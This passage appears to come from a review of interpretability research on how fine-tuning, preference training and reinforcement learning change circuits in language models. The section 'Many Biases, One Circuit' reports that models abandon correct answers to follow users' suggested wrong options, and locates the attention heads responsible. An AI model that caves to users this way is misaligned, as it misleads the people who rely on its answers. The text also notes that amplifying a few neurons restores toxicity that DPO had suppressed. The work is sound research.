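Llama scores 0.66 with its own 72-node circuit and 0.77 with Goat's 175-node circuit, so at least some of the extra nodes must already have been useful in Llama, even though its own circuit left them out. Fine-tuning did not create the function of those nodes, though it may have made them more important.

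The score of 0.77 is also higher than the full Llama model's. Prakash and colleagues suggest that some heads make the right answer less likely, like the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small, and that Goat's circuit leaves them out. This makes Llama's faithfulness of 1.00 less impressive, because a circuit can match the full model's accuracy when the effects of the useful and harmful heads it leaves out cancel.

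Arithmetic training may also have improved entity tracking partly by weakening heads that interfere with the task. Removing the heads outside Goat's circuit raises Llama's accuracy by 11 points, out of a 16-point gap with Goat, without using any fine-tuned weights. Removing the same heads from Goat does not help. This explanation is far from settled, because removing the heads outside FLoat's circuit raises Llama's accuracy by only 3 points, which could be sampling error with 500 prompts. Weakening only the interfering heads in Llama would test it directly.

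Both large circuits are also incomplete. If a circuit is complete, removing some of its nodes should lower accuracy as much in the full model as in the circuit alone. Without its 68 value fetchers, FLoat still answered 51% of prompts correctly, but its circuit alone answered only 8%. In Llama, the corresponding figures were 19% and 0%. Either the searches missed other heads that fetch the object, or backup heads take over when the main ones are removed.

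Prakash and colleagues report no noise floor, but their lists of heads allow a rough comparison. Goat's and FLoat's circuits have 175 nodes each and share 113 of them, a Jaccard similarity of 0.48. The two models had the same base, training data and accuracy, and still more than a third of the nodes in each circuit are absent from the other. But of the 121 nodes that each circuit has beyond Llama's, 69 are the same. So the extra nodes are not just noise, even if the searches overcounted the new ones.

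### Heads that do not fit their labels

Five heads (14.13, 15.13, 15.18, 18.3 and 18.28) also appear to change role, from value fetchers in Llama to position transmitters in Goat. Both groups act at the last token, so these are the same nodes under a different label. Counting them would raise the number of shared nodes from 54 to 59. In FLoat, four of the five are still value fetchers, so arithmetic data alone does not explain the difference.

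*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) gives a reason to doubt some of the original labels. The researchers, who include four of the original study's five, re-tested Llama's 40 value fetchers on 500 prompts. A value fetcher should attend to the right object more than to anything else, but only 12 of the 40 did so on more than half of the prompts.

Head 14.13 did this on only 2% of prompts, so it may never have been a value fetcher, and its label in Goat may fit it better in both models. The other four relabelled heads did it on 53–89%, so a change of role is more plausible for them. Head 24.5 attended mainly to the right object on 17% of prompts, and on 66% its output most favoured a wrong object.

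Some of these failures may come from prompts that Llama answers wrongly. Still, the group can carry the object even if many of its heads do so only sometimes. DCM and cross-model patching both treated these heads as a group, so they support the claim that the group's role persisted but provide much weaker evidence about any single head.

### How models find the right object

Researchers call the link between an object and its box a binding. Many studies have found that models use the order of items to retrieve bound information, as Prakash and colleagues proposed. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order alone is not enough when a list is long. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and separated three ways of finding the coin in Box R:

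- by position: take the object from the second statement
- by the lexical route: take the object whose statement mentions R
- by the reflexive route: follow a pointer to "coin" itself, which an earlier step has already retrieved.

They designed pairs of prompts in which each route leads to a different answer, and copied the activation at the last token from one prompt to the other. In lists of 20 items, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the other answers were items near the patched position. For one task in Gemma-2-2B, a formula combining all three routes matched the model's predicted probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability.

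This matters for the fine-tuning result because Prakash and colleagues' tests would probably have missed the reflexive route. Their statements name the object before the box. Information in these models moves only forwards through the text, so the representation of "coin" cannot include the letter that comes after it, which rules out the lexical route. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely on the pointer in such cases.

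But a pointer works only if the object it points to is in the prompt. In the DCM test for objects, the original prompt never contains the alternate prompt's answer, so a patched pointer would have no object to point to. Arithmetic training could have strengthened the pointer, the position signal or both. Running Gur-Arieh and colleagues' prompt pairs on Llama and Goat would help distinguish these possibilities.

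The order of steps has held up better than the account of what information passes between them. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found the same four groups in CodeLlama-13B, a larger model with extra training on code. They compared the circuit for objects that were in a box from the start with the circuit for objects that a later sentence puts there. The two circuits shared very few position detectors or structure readers. But when the researchers swapped one group at a time between the circuits, the structure readers were the most interchangeable. Both circuits also encoded position in much the same directions. Llama and Goat could therefore share a mechanism even though their lists of components overlap little.

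*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies prompts in which two boxes swap their contents. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 38 of 672 heads reached an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random heads. Oh and Demberg found a similar sequence of roles in Gemma and Llama models, but the binding signal appeared in both the queries and the keys of the relevant heads in Gemma, and mainly in the keys in Llama. They used Prakash and colleagues' roles as a guide when interpreting the heads, which partly explains the similarity in roles but not the difference in encoding.

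### How far the result extends

The improvement that the study set out to explain may be narrow. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested Llama and FLoat on the original version of the task, in which statements and questions have the same form and objects can move. When no operation affected a box, FLoat scored 89.3% and Llama 97.9%. When at least one did, FLoat scored 5.9% and Llama 4.3%, and neither beat a baseline of guessing from the objects mentioned with that box. Three other comparisons between models with and without extra mathematical training also showed no consistent benefit.

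Arithmetic training therefore improved Llama's entity tracking only when the boxes were static and the object came before the letter. The circuit comparison explains at most that gain.

The comparison also covers only one task and one base model, so the Goat and FLoat results do not independently confirm each other. Before fine-tuning, Llama already had a working circuit and answered two-thirds of the prompts correctly, so training could improve that circuit and there was less need for a new one.

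## Fine-tuning on tasks the base model does badly

Llama-7B already answered two-thirds of the box questions before fine-tuning, so training had a working circuit to improve. Wang and colleagues (not the group that mapped the IOI circuit) object that people usually fine-tune a model on tasks it can't yet do. They chose arithmetic tasks that the base model mostly fails, and concluded that fine-tuning keeps most of the components but reorganises their connections into a new circuit. The evidence for a new circuit is weaker than it looks, because edges would change more than nodes even without rewiring.

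### Arithmetic in three models

Most of the results come from Pythia-1.4B. Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset and used the rest to find circuits and measure accuracy.

| Task | Example | Accuracy before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting, up to 100 | 12 + 7 = | 46.9% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Adding and subtracting, up to 500 | The same, with larger numbers | 9.9% | 69.7% | 63.6% |
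| Multiplying and dividing | 26 * 15 = | 39.8% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Number sequences | 26, 66, 106, 146, | 15.7% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | LCM(200, 400) = | 18.8% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Linear functions | Values of y = 5x + 201 | 32.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

They used EAP-IG to find a circuit before training and at ten checkpoints during it, and kept 5% of the edges each time. Their change rate is the average change per interval between checkpoints, relative to the size of the first circuit:

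$$\text{change rate} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n\,N} \times 100\%$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of nodes (or edges) that changed in interval $k$, $n$ is the number of intervals, and $N$ is the number of nodes (or edges) in the first circuit. Suppose a circuit of 1,000 edges gains 100 and loses 100 in one interval, then gains 50 and loses 50 in the next. If gains and losses both count as changes, its change rate is the average of 20% and 10%, or 15%.

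In the tasks on addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the new nodes were in the middle and later layers. The edges that were added or removed were concentrated in the middle layers, and the earliest layers hardly changed.

The number of changes fell from one checkpoint to the next as accuracy rose, which Wang and colleagues call convergence. They saw the same two patterns with full fine-tuning, LoRA and two other parameter-efficient methods, AdaLoRA and IA3. AdaLoRA shifts LoRA's trainable parameters towards the matrices where they matter most, while IA3 only learns to scale some activations up or down. IA3 trains the fewest parameters and changed the circuits least. On addition and subtraction, the patterns also held in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and OPT, the largest model, had the highest change rates.

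The circuit may appear to converge only because the weights were moving less. Once a model gets most of its training examples right, the gradients are small, and any circuit will look steadier from one checkpoint to the next. Dividing the change in the circuit by the distance the weights moved would show whether the circuit itself was settling.

### Would edges change more anyway?

Pythia-1.4B has about 231,000 edges, counted by the method that gives 32,491 for GPT-2 small, but only 408 components (attention heads and MLP layers). A circuit containing 5% of the edges therefore has about 11,600, or 28 for every component in the model. A component leaves the circuit only when it loses all its edges. If a component has three edges in the circuit, and each has an independent 20% chance of dropping out, the component has less than a 1% chance of leaving.

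Noise alone would make edges look less stable than nodes. If every component had 28 edges that appeared and disappeared independently, the gap would be far larger than two or three to one. The components that change are probably those connected by only one or two edges.

The noise can be large. Méloux and colleagues found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56 under resampling. For two circuits of equal size, that means replacing 28% of the edges, which would count as a change rate of 56% even without training. Their models and tasks were different, and reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint cancels some noise, so the level for the arithmetic circuits may be much lower, though it is unlikely to be zero.

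Wang and colleagues measured something close to a floor. They altered between 10% and 90% of the prompts, for example changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, and compared the edges of the circuits found before and after. The circuits were much more stable in the pretrained and fine-tuned models than in a randomly initialised one. However, Wang and colleagues computed this stability score only for edges, and did not subtract it from the changes between checkpoints.

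The missing control is a separate noise floor for nodes and for edges, measured within a single checkpoint. If edges also differ two to three times as much as nodes within one checkpoint, the ratio is not evidence about fine-tuning.

A comparison with random circuits is also useful, but it shows only whether two circuits overlap more than expected by chance, not whether their remaining differences are real. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, reports an edge Jaccard of 0.53 between IOI circuits from different seeds. That is 205 times what random sets of the same sizes would give, and 93% of the smaller circuit's edges are also in the larger one.

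A more direct test is to run the base model's edges in the fine-tuned model. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) did this for factual recall in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on updated Wikipedia articles for ten epochs (passes through the data) and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring edges at each epoch, a number taken from *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), an earlier study of circuits during continued pretraining. Overlap with the base model's circuit fell sharply in the first epoch and kept falling.

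Mousavi and colleagues ran a transfer test that kept only the base model's circuit. The circuit was most successful at putting the right answer among the top ten predictions in the last epochs, when it overlapped least with the newly found circuits. The old edges still worked, which is evidence against the paper's conclusion that training kept rewriting the circuitry for recall. A circuit of 50,000 edges is large, which makes transfer easier, but the result shows that edge overlap can be a misleading measure of rewiring.

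Some indirect evidence suggests that the edge changes in the arithmetic study are more than noise. Wang and colleagues picked the five layers whose edges had changed most, gave them larger LoRA matrices and trained the base model again. Accuracy on sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they picked five layers at random. On multiplication and division, the gain was only half a percentage point.

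Using the edge changes to choose layers helped, which suggests the changes were not pure noise. But they were concentrated in the middle of the network, and middle layers may be a good place for extra parameters regardless of the circuit. Picking five middle layers without any circuit analysis would test this. On sequences, the chosen layers also had up to twice the learning rate of the others, and the paper does not report whether the random layers did.

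### What a faithful circuit means when the model is wrong

Before fine-tuning, the circuits' faithfulness was already 77.5% for addition and subtraction and above 80% for the other main tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparison is valid even though the base model does badly. Their formula is

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{|F(M)-F(C)|}{F(M)}$$

where $F(M)$ is the full model's performance and $F(C)$ is the circuit's. They name KL divergence as the measure of performance but do not say what the predictions diverge from. It can't be the full model's own predictions, because $F(M)$ would then be zero.

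Every measure of faithfulness compares the circuit with the model's behaviour, not with the right answer. Suppose a model answers 104 to 61 + 45 and 14 to 61 − 45. Both answers are wrong, but a circuit that reproduces them is perfectly faithful. It may contain parts that read the operator and produce a number of about the right size, but no part that adds. The circuit of a model that can add would then look "new" by comparison, but only because the two models are doing different things.

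The stability test doesn't settle this either, because a model can guess consistently. Li and Subramani had a related problem in OLMo, where accuracy was near chance, so removing a circuit could barely lower it.

One remedy is to find the circuit, before and after fine-tuning, using only problems that the base model already gets right. Out of 1,000 held-out problems for each range of numbers, Pythia-1.4B would initially get about 469 right with numbers up to 100 and 99 right with numbers up to 500. If the circuit stayed the same on these problems, fine-tuning would have extended an existing method to more problems. If it changed even on these, there would be much stronger evidence that the model had learned a new method.

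*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) makes the bolder claim that fine-tuning gives Mistral-7B mechanisms for IOI that the base model lacks. Its evidence is that the circuit it predicts fine-tuning will produce has more intermediate nodes than the base model's circuit. A larger circuit is poor evidence for this, because Goat's circuit was more than twice the size of Llama's and still worked in Llama.

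### Models whose original mechanism is known

Researchers can know a model's mechanism before fine-tuning if they build the model for that purpose. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. It also studies small transformers trained on strings from an artificial grammar.

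In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the training data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could take a shortcut by counting *a* and adding one.

When the model had rarely counted *b* in pretraining, it took the shortcut. It seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*, but after fine-tuning with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and damaged the new one. A linear classifier could still predict the number of *a*s from the model's activations. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of existing abilities a wrapper.

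They also trained the model to count *a* again. A model that had often counted *b* in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and one that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000. A model that had originally learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. This last model serves as a control, because fast relearning is weak evidence that the old ability survived unless a model without that ability learns more slowly.

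Fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation. In the compiled model, attention stayed on *a* in most conditions, but it changed when the learning rate was high and the data contained no shortcut. The wrapper therefore results partly from lower learning rates and from data that the old mechanism can almost handle.

Jain and colleagues found something similar in small models trained on children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. With one method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as in a baseline model that had never seen twists. After 30 steps of training to bring twists back, the share was 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the baseline. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests very small samples, but the fine-tuned models' loss also fell faster than the baselines'.

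These experiments mainly test what happens to an old ability, whereas the arithmetic study examines how a model gains a new one. Both results could hold for the same model, which might form new connections for long addition and still keep everything it used before.

### Good and bad training data for IOI

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) studied a task that the model already does almost perfectly, the opposite of the case in the arithmetic study. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs and used path patching to search for the circuit again at several points. They also ran the original circuit's heads in each fine-tuned model. The last column is derived from their figures.

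| Epochs | Logit difference, full model | New circuit | Original circuit's share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 79% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 80% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 89% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 98% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 98% |

Chhabra and colleagues call this amplification. Heads in the original circuit became stronger. For example, name-mover 9.9 attended less to the giver. New heads joined the circuit and duplicated existing roles, and backup head 10.10 became a regular name-mover, with its direct contribution rising from 0.4 to 1.8. The copy-suppression heads also grew stronger, although they work against the right answer.

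The circuit kept growing, by about 40% between the first and the hundredth epoch on the paper's measure. But the original heads accounted for almost the whole effect by the end, so counting only the new heads would overstate how much the mechanism had changed. GPT-2 small already gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one nearly every time, so much of the rise in the logit difference is extra confidence on sentences like those in its training data.

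They then trained the model on wrong answers. In one dataset, each sentence ended with the giver's name instead of the receiver's. After five epochs, the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name-movers now copied the giver's name, and the S-inhibition heads had lost nearly all their influence. The model still used the same heads, but their roles had changed, much as in the invented example where the heads switched to marking the other name.

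Chhabra and colleagues were surprised that the copy-suppression heads also switched and now lowered the giver's logit. But these heads lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to repeat, so when the name-mover heads switch names, the copy-suppression heads should switch too, even if their own weights stay the same. Restoring the copy-suppression heads' original weights in the corrupted model would test this.

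A second dataset ended each sentence with a random name. After three epochs the model still slightly preferred the right name, but that name's logit was 21.70, barely above the 21.40 for an unrelated name. Here the S-inhibition heads had begun to suppress both names in the sentence. A third dataset replaced the second mention of the giver with a random name, and the mechanism hardly changed.

Retraining the damaged models on correct sentences restored the heads' old roles within a few epochs. The old mechanism may have survived fine-tuning, as in the counting models, or fine-tuning may have erased the heads' roles but left those heads well placed to relearn them from correct IOI data. A baseline model that never had the circuit, like the one Jain and colleagues used, would help to distinguish these explanations.

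### Circuits at every step of fine-tuning

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 much more closely, at 20 points in each of ten epochs. The components of their circuits are single weight matrices, such as the one that computes a head's queries. They fine-tuned all the weights on a target task while also training the model to keep its performance on another task.

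They avoid the cut-off problem by adding up the changes in every edge's effect:

$$CD = \sum_{i,j}\left|I^{\theta}_{i\to j} - I^{\theta'}_{i\to j}\right|$$

Here $I_{i\to j}$ is the effect of patching the edge from $i$ to $j$, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights at two points in training. An edge whose effect falls from just above a threshold to just below it adds almost nothing to this distance. They also drew two samples of prompts at each point and measured how well the edge rankings from the two samples agreed.

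| Target task in Mistral-7B | Distance, attention | Distance, MLPs | Agreement between samples, attention | Agreement, MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| FEVER (facts) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

(The distances are in units of 0.00001.)

Attention changed about twice as much as the MLPs, and Chen and colleagues conclude that skills, which depend on attention, shift more than stored knowledge. But attention was less consistent between two samples from the same model, so some of its larger distance could be noise. The agreement score can't be subtracted from the distance to correct for this, because it is a rank correlation. Computing the distance between the two samples at a single point would give a usable baseline for the noise. If the distance is a plain sum, as the formula implies, attention may also score higher because more edges connect to it.

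They then tested whether a circuit found before fine-tuning could be used to choose which weights to train. On arithmetic, training only the 800 matrices in the base model's circuit worked no better than training 800 random ones. Using the circuit from an already fine-tuned model worked better. This fits Wang and colleagues' successful layer selection, which also relied on a circuit found after fine-tuning.

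### Strengthening or rewiring

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a paper on preference training and reinforcement learning, summarizes earlier studies, which often found that fine-tuning strengthens, wraps or bypasses an existing mechanism. Which of these happens probably depends first on what the model can already do. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, circuits changed less when the model had already mastered the task, though they changed even when it started with every answer right.

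The training data matters too. Chhabra and colleagues tested versions of GPT-2 small that had not been trained on IOI sentences. The logit difference was 3.46 after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, almost the same as in the original model, and 5.39 after fine-tuning on instructions. A single epoch on IOI sentences raised it to 6.32. Data close to the task strengthened the circuit most when the answers were right, but equally close data with wrong answers reversed the roles of the circuit's heads. To strengthen a circuit, the data must therefore also match what the circuit already does. Training on other tasks at the same time can add to the movement. When Chen and colleagues went from no extra tasks to ten, the distance for attention on induction rose from 1.43 to 1.85.

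The disagreement is partly about what to count. Wang and colleagues contrast their result with the studies of entity tracking and IOI, where fine-tuning mostly added components. Those studies compared heads and their roles, whereas Wang and colleagues compared thousands of individual edges, and they also found that most nodes stayed. All three results are compatible with a model that keeps its main components, adds some more and changes how strongly they are connected.

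The arithmetic tasks could help separate the effect of starting ability from that of the choice of unit (nodes or edges), because Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on addition and subtraction falls from 47% to 10% as the numbers grow. If low ability causes rewiring, the change in edges above the noise floor should be greatest for the largest numbers. But larger numbers are also harder to add, so a cleaner test would be to fine-tune several pretraining checkpoints of the same model on the same problems and count both nodes and edges.

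## Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

The fine-tuning studies so far trained a model on one narrow task. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers use much broader training, called post-training, usually in several stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on conversations. Many developers then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. A last stage of reinforcement learning often rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, such as solutions to maths problems.

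There is fairly good evidence that particular heads and neurons persist through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The evidence that the connections between them persist is weaker. A model can also behave very differently after these stages even if it keeps the same components.

### Heads that follow a hint to a wrong answer

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin followed one mechanism through the post-training of two model families. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, a piece of added text that points to a wrong option without giving any real evidence for it. They used four kinds of cue:

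- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- an earlier example that shows the same question with a wrong label.

A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option when the cue is present. The models range from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and include Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral. OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 also have public checkpoints from between post-training stages. Tulu-3 starts from the Llama-3.1 base models.

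To find the heads responsible, Gupta, Zhang and Jin replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on the prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many wrong answers this reversed. Patching the top eight together reversed 69–92% of the wrong answers in the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight reversed only 44%, so the effect is more spread out.

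The four biases share most of this mechanism. In the two models tested, heads chosen using three kinds of cue also reversed 60–98% of the errors caused by the fourth.

The researchers describe the mechanism as a route from "reader" heads, which attend to the letter of the cued option, to "writer" heads, which affect the answer. These roles are less certain than the list of heads, since a head may attend to a letter because the model is already about to choose it. The researchers tested the route only in Gemma-2-2b. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 errors, but only one error when they held the writers' outputs fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed ten errors, and three errors with the writers' outputs fixed, so the writers also pass on the effects of other heads.

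### Testing whether the heads predate post-training

Assistants take prompts in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in that format even without a cue, so there were few correct answers for the cue to change. The table compares each base model with its assistant version on questions that both answered correctly without the cue.

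| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, assistant | Chat format, base | Chat format, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

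In chat format, post-training seems to make four of the models cave more. In plain text, only OLMo-2 still shows the increase, and it is no longer significant when the researchers score the model's generated text. Someone who searched for the circuit only in chat format would find nothing to patch in the Llama base model, and might conclude that post-training had built the circuit.

Base models already follow cues in plain text, but those results don't show that they use the same heads to do it. To test this, Gupta, Zhang and Jin copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into Tulu-3. Tulu-3 caved 81–82% of the time with the copied weights and 80% with its own. Copying weights can change caving, since putting the first 12 layers of Tulu-3 into the base model raised its rate from 21% to 90%. The weights of these six heads therefore don't explain the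 difference between the two models in chat format. But the copied heads still received their inputs from the rest of Tulu-3, so this test cannot show that the base model uses them.

A patching experiment in the Llama-3.1-8B base model gives more direct evidence. Putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question made this model give in when prompted in chat format. Patching six heads that the researchers had found in Meta's assistant version undid 53% of the resulting errors, compared with at most 7% for random sets of heads. The three writer heads alone undid 48%, and the three reader heads alone undid 2%. The model had its original pretrained weights, so the writer heads could already carry the effect of a cue before post-training. The experiment covers only one model, and about half of the effect must run through other components.

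### What post-training adjusts

Very little training can produce caving in chat format. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune the Llama base model on 200 general assistant examples that contained no cues. On questions where Meta's assistant caves, the tuned model chose the cued option 86–94% of the time. Tulu-3 did so 80% of the time after supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads from Meta's assistant undid 54–73% of the tuned models' errors.

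Some of this change occurred because the model learned to answer questions in chat format. Its accuracy without a cue rose from 3% before the 200 examples to about 50% afterwards. But the format also has an effect of its own. One comparison used 41 prompts that the base model answered correctly without a cue, whether or not the eight preceding dialogue turns had chat roles. With a cue, the model caved on 46% of these prompts when the turns had roles and on none when the same text had no roles. This result needs replication because the 41 prompts come from only 11 questions and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

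The final reinforcement learning stage increased the effect of cues. Gupta, Zhang and Jin measured susceptibility, how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option. It rose between the DPO checkpoint and the final one in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. On suggestions of varying strength, it rose by about 0.075 in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, where reinforcement learning had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B model.

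To find where this increase comes from, they ran one checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other produces on the same prompt. They did this in the six layers just below the first reader head and left everything else alone. If $S$ is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{DPO}}}{S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{DPO}}}$$

when the DPO checkpoint receives the patterns. If susceptibility is 0.20 after DPO, 0.27 after reinforcement learning and 0.25 after the swap, $M$ is 0.71. The measured values were between 0.61 and 0.73 in both model families and in both directions.

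The first controls in Tulu-3 failed the researchers' own test because some random sets of six layers did just as well (0.63–0.74). However, these sets included layer 17, which holds the main writer head. The researchers then drew 20 more random sets for each model family, excluding the circuit's layers and the six layers below it, and all scored below 0.3. They had noticed layer 17's role on the same questions, so testing on new questions would make the result more convincing.

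Changing only the reader heads' attention to the cue had no effect in Tulu-3 and accounted for just over a third of the difference in OLMo-2. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have changed much of the input to the heads rather than the heads themselves. Comparing the top eight heads before and after this stage could easily miss that change.

The same mechanism also makes models follow correct suggestions. Cutting attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of its original level in Gemma-2-2b removed 75% of the caving to wrong suggestions and 76% of the accuracy gained from correct ones. The circuit explains much less outside multiple choice. On open questions where the user states a wrong belief, patching it reversed 16% of Gemma-2-2b's errors and 7% of Llama's. In Llama, this was barely better than patching random heads.

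### Bypassing an ability or selecting a circuit

Preference training can suppress a behaviour without removing the components that produce it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Before training, they had identified MLP neurons that make toxic words more likely. Each neuron adds

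$$\sigma(x \cdot k)\,v$$

to the residual stream. Here $x$ is the neuron's input, $k$ determines which inputs activate it, $v$ is what it writes, and $\sigma$ is a function that is close to zero for most negative numbers.

DPO barely changed $k$ or $v$. Instead, many tiny weight changes in earlier layers together shifted $x$, so the toxic neurons activated less. In the small counting models that Jain and colleagues studied, wrappers also left an old ability in place, but a handful of neurons were enough to hide it.

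Lee and colleagues then multiplied $k$ by ten for seven of the toxic neurons, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. This is good evidence that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but weaker evidence that the original behaviour returned. According to the formula, multiplying $k$ by ten cannot make a negative $x \cdot k$ positive, so it mostly amplifies neurons that are still active. Making the same change in the original model would show how much toxicity this amplification adds by itself.

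Post-training may also affect when a model uses a circuit. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) compared the base, supervised and DPO versions of OLMo-2. They gave the models the same question with different instructions, such as to name an adjective's opposite or its comparative form. All three versions formed a representation of the task at the last token of the instruction, before the question. Copying this representation into a prompt without the instruction raised the correct answer's rank.

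In the 1-billion-parameter models, mostly the same heads were active in the early layers for every instruction, but the active heads in the later layers varied with the instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the representation selects a circuit, and that a base model can form the representation but needs instruction tuning to use it this way. The evidence for selection comes from tracing where the heads attend, without intervening on them, so it shows a difference in activity but not its cause.

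They also found that copying the representations at two layers together often helped more than the sum of the gains from copying each one separately. Patching one component at a time can miss this kind of effect too.

The training method can affect which type of component a behavior depends on. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that refusals in Gemma-2-9B depended mainly on MLPs after supervised training on reasoning chains, but not after two other kinds of training. It also reports that refusals in Qwen-3-8B depended mainly on MLPs after all three.

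### Does reinforcement learning preserve more of a circuit?

Models often lose older skills when they learn new ones, and several studies have found that reinforcement learning causes less of this forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning also preserves more of a model's circuits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with each method, so their "base" model was already an assistant. For reinforcement learning they used a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group.

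They found a circuit in each model by learning a mask value for every attention head, much as Prakash and colleagues did for entity tracking. They made the alternate prompts by, for example, swapping the answer options. Retention is how much of the original circuit the new one contains.

The original circuit had 297 heads, or 51.6% of the model's total. Supervised fine-tuning retained about 52% of them and reinforcement learning about 68%. Among models that scored above 65% on the new task, the highest band, reinforcement learning's lead in retention was 15.8 percentage points.

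With circuits this large, much of the overlap is due to chance. The circuit had about 265 heads after supervised fine-tuning and 296 after reinforcement learning. Random sets of heads of those sizes would contain 46% and 51% of the original circuit. Retention after supervised fine-tuning was therefore only slightly above chance, and circuit size can explain about 5 points of the 16-point difference between the methods.

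Rojas Nunez and colleagues report no noise floor. In their figures for successive epochs, supervised fine-tuning is at 59.0% and reinforcement learning at 72.5% after two epochs, several points higher than in the main figures. Reinforcement learning is higher in both sets, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The comparison also did not control for how much each method changed the weights. The researchers grouped models by their score on the new task, which avoids comparing a well-trained model with one that has hardly learned anything. But two models with the same score can be very different distances from their starting weights, and a smaller update would probably preserve more of a circuit whichever method produced it. The reinforcement learning model's output probabilities had moved further from the original's, but we cannot infer from this how far its weights had moved. Comparing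 checkpoints with similar scores and similar weight changes would be a fairer test.

The order of training is unclear too. The paper's method section describes reinforcement learning as continuing from the supervised model, but its training curves start both methods at 100% retention. If reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, its higher retention would mean that some heads had left the circuit and then rejoined it, rather than staying in it throughout.

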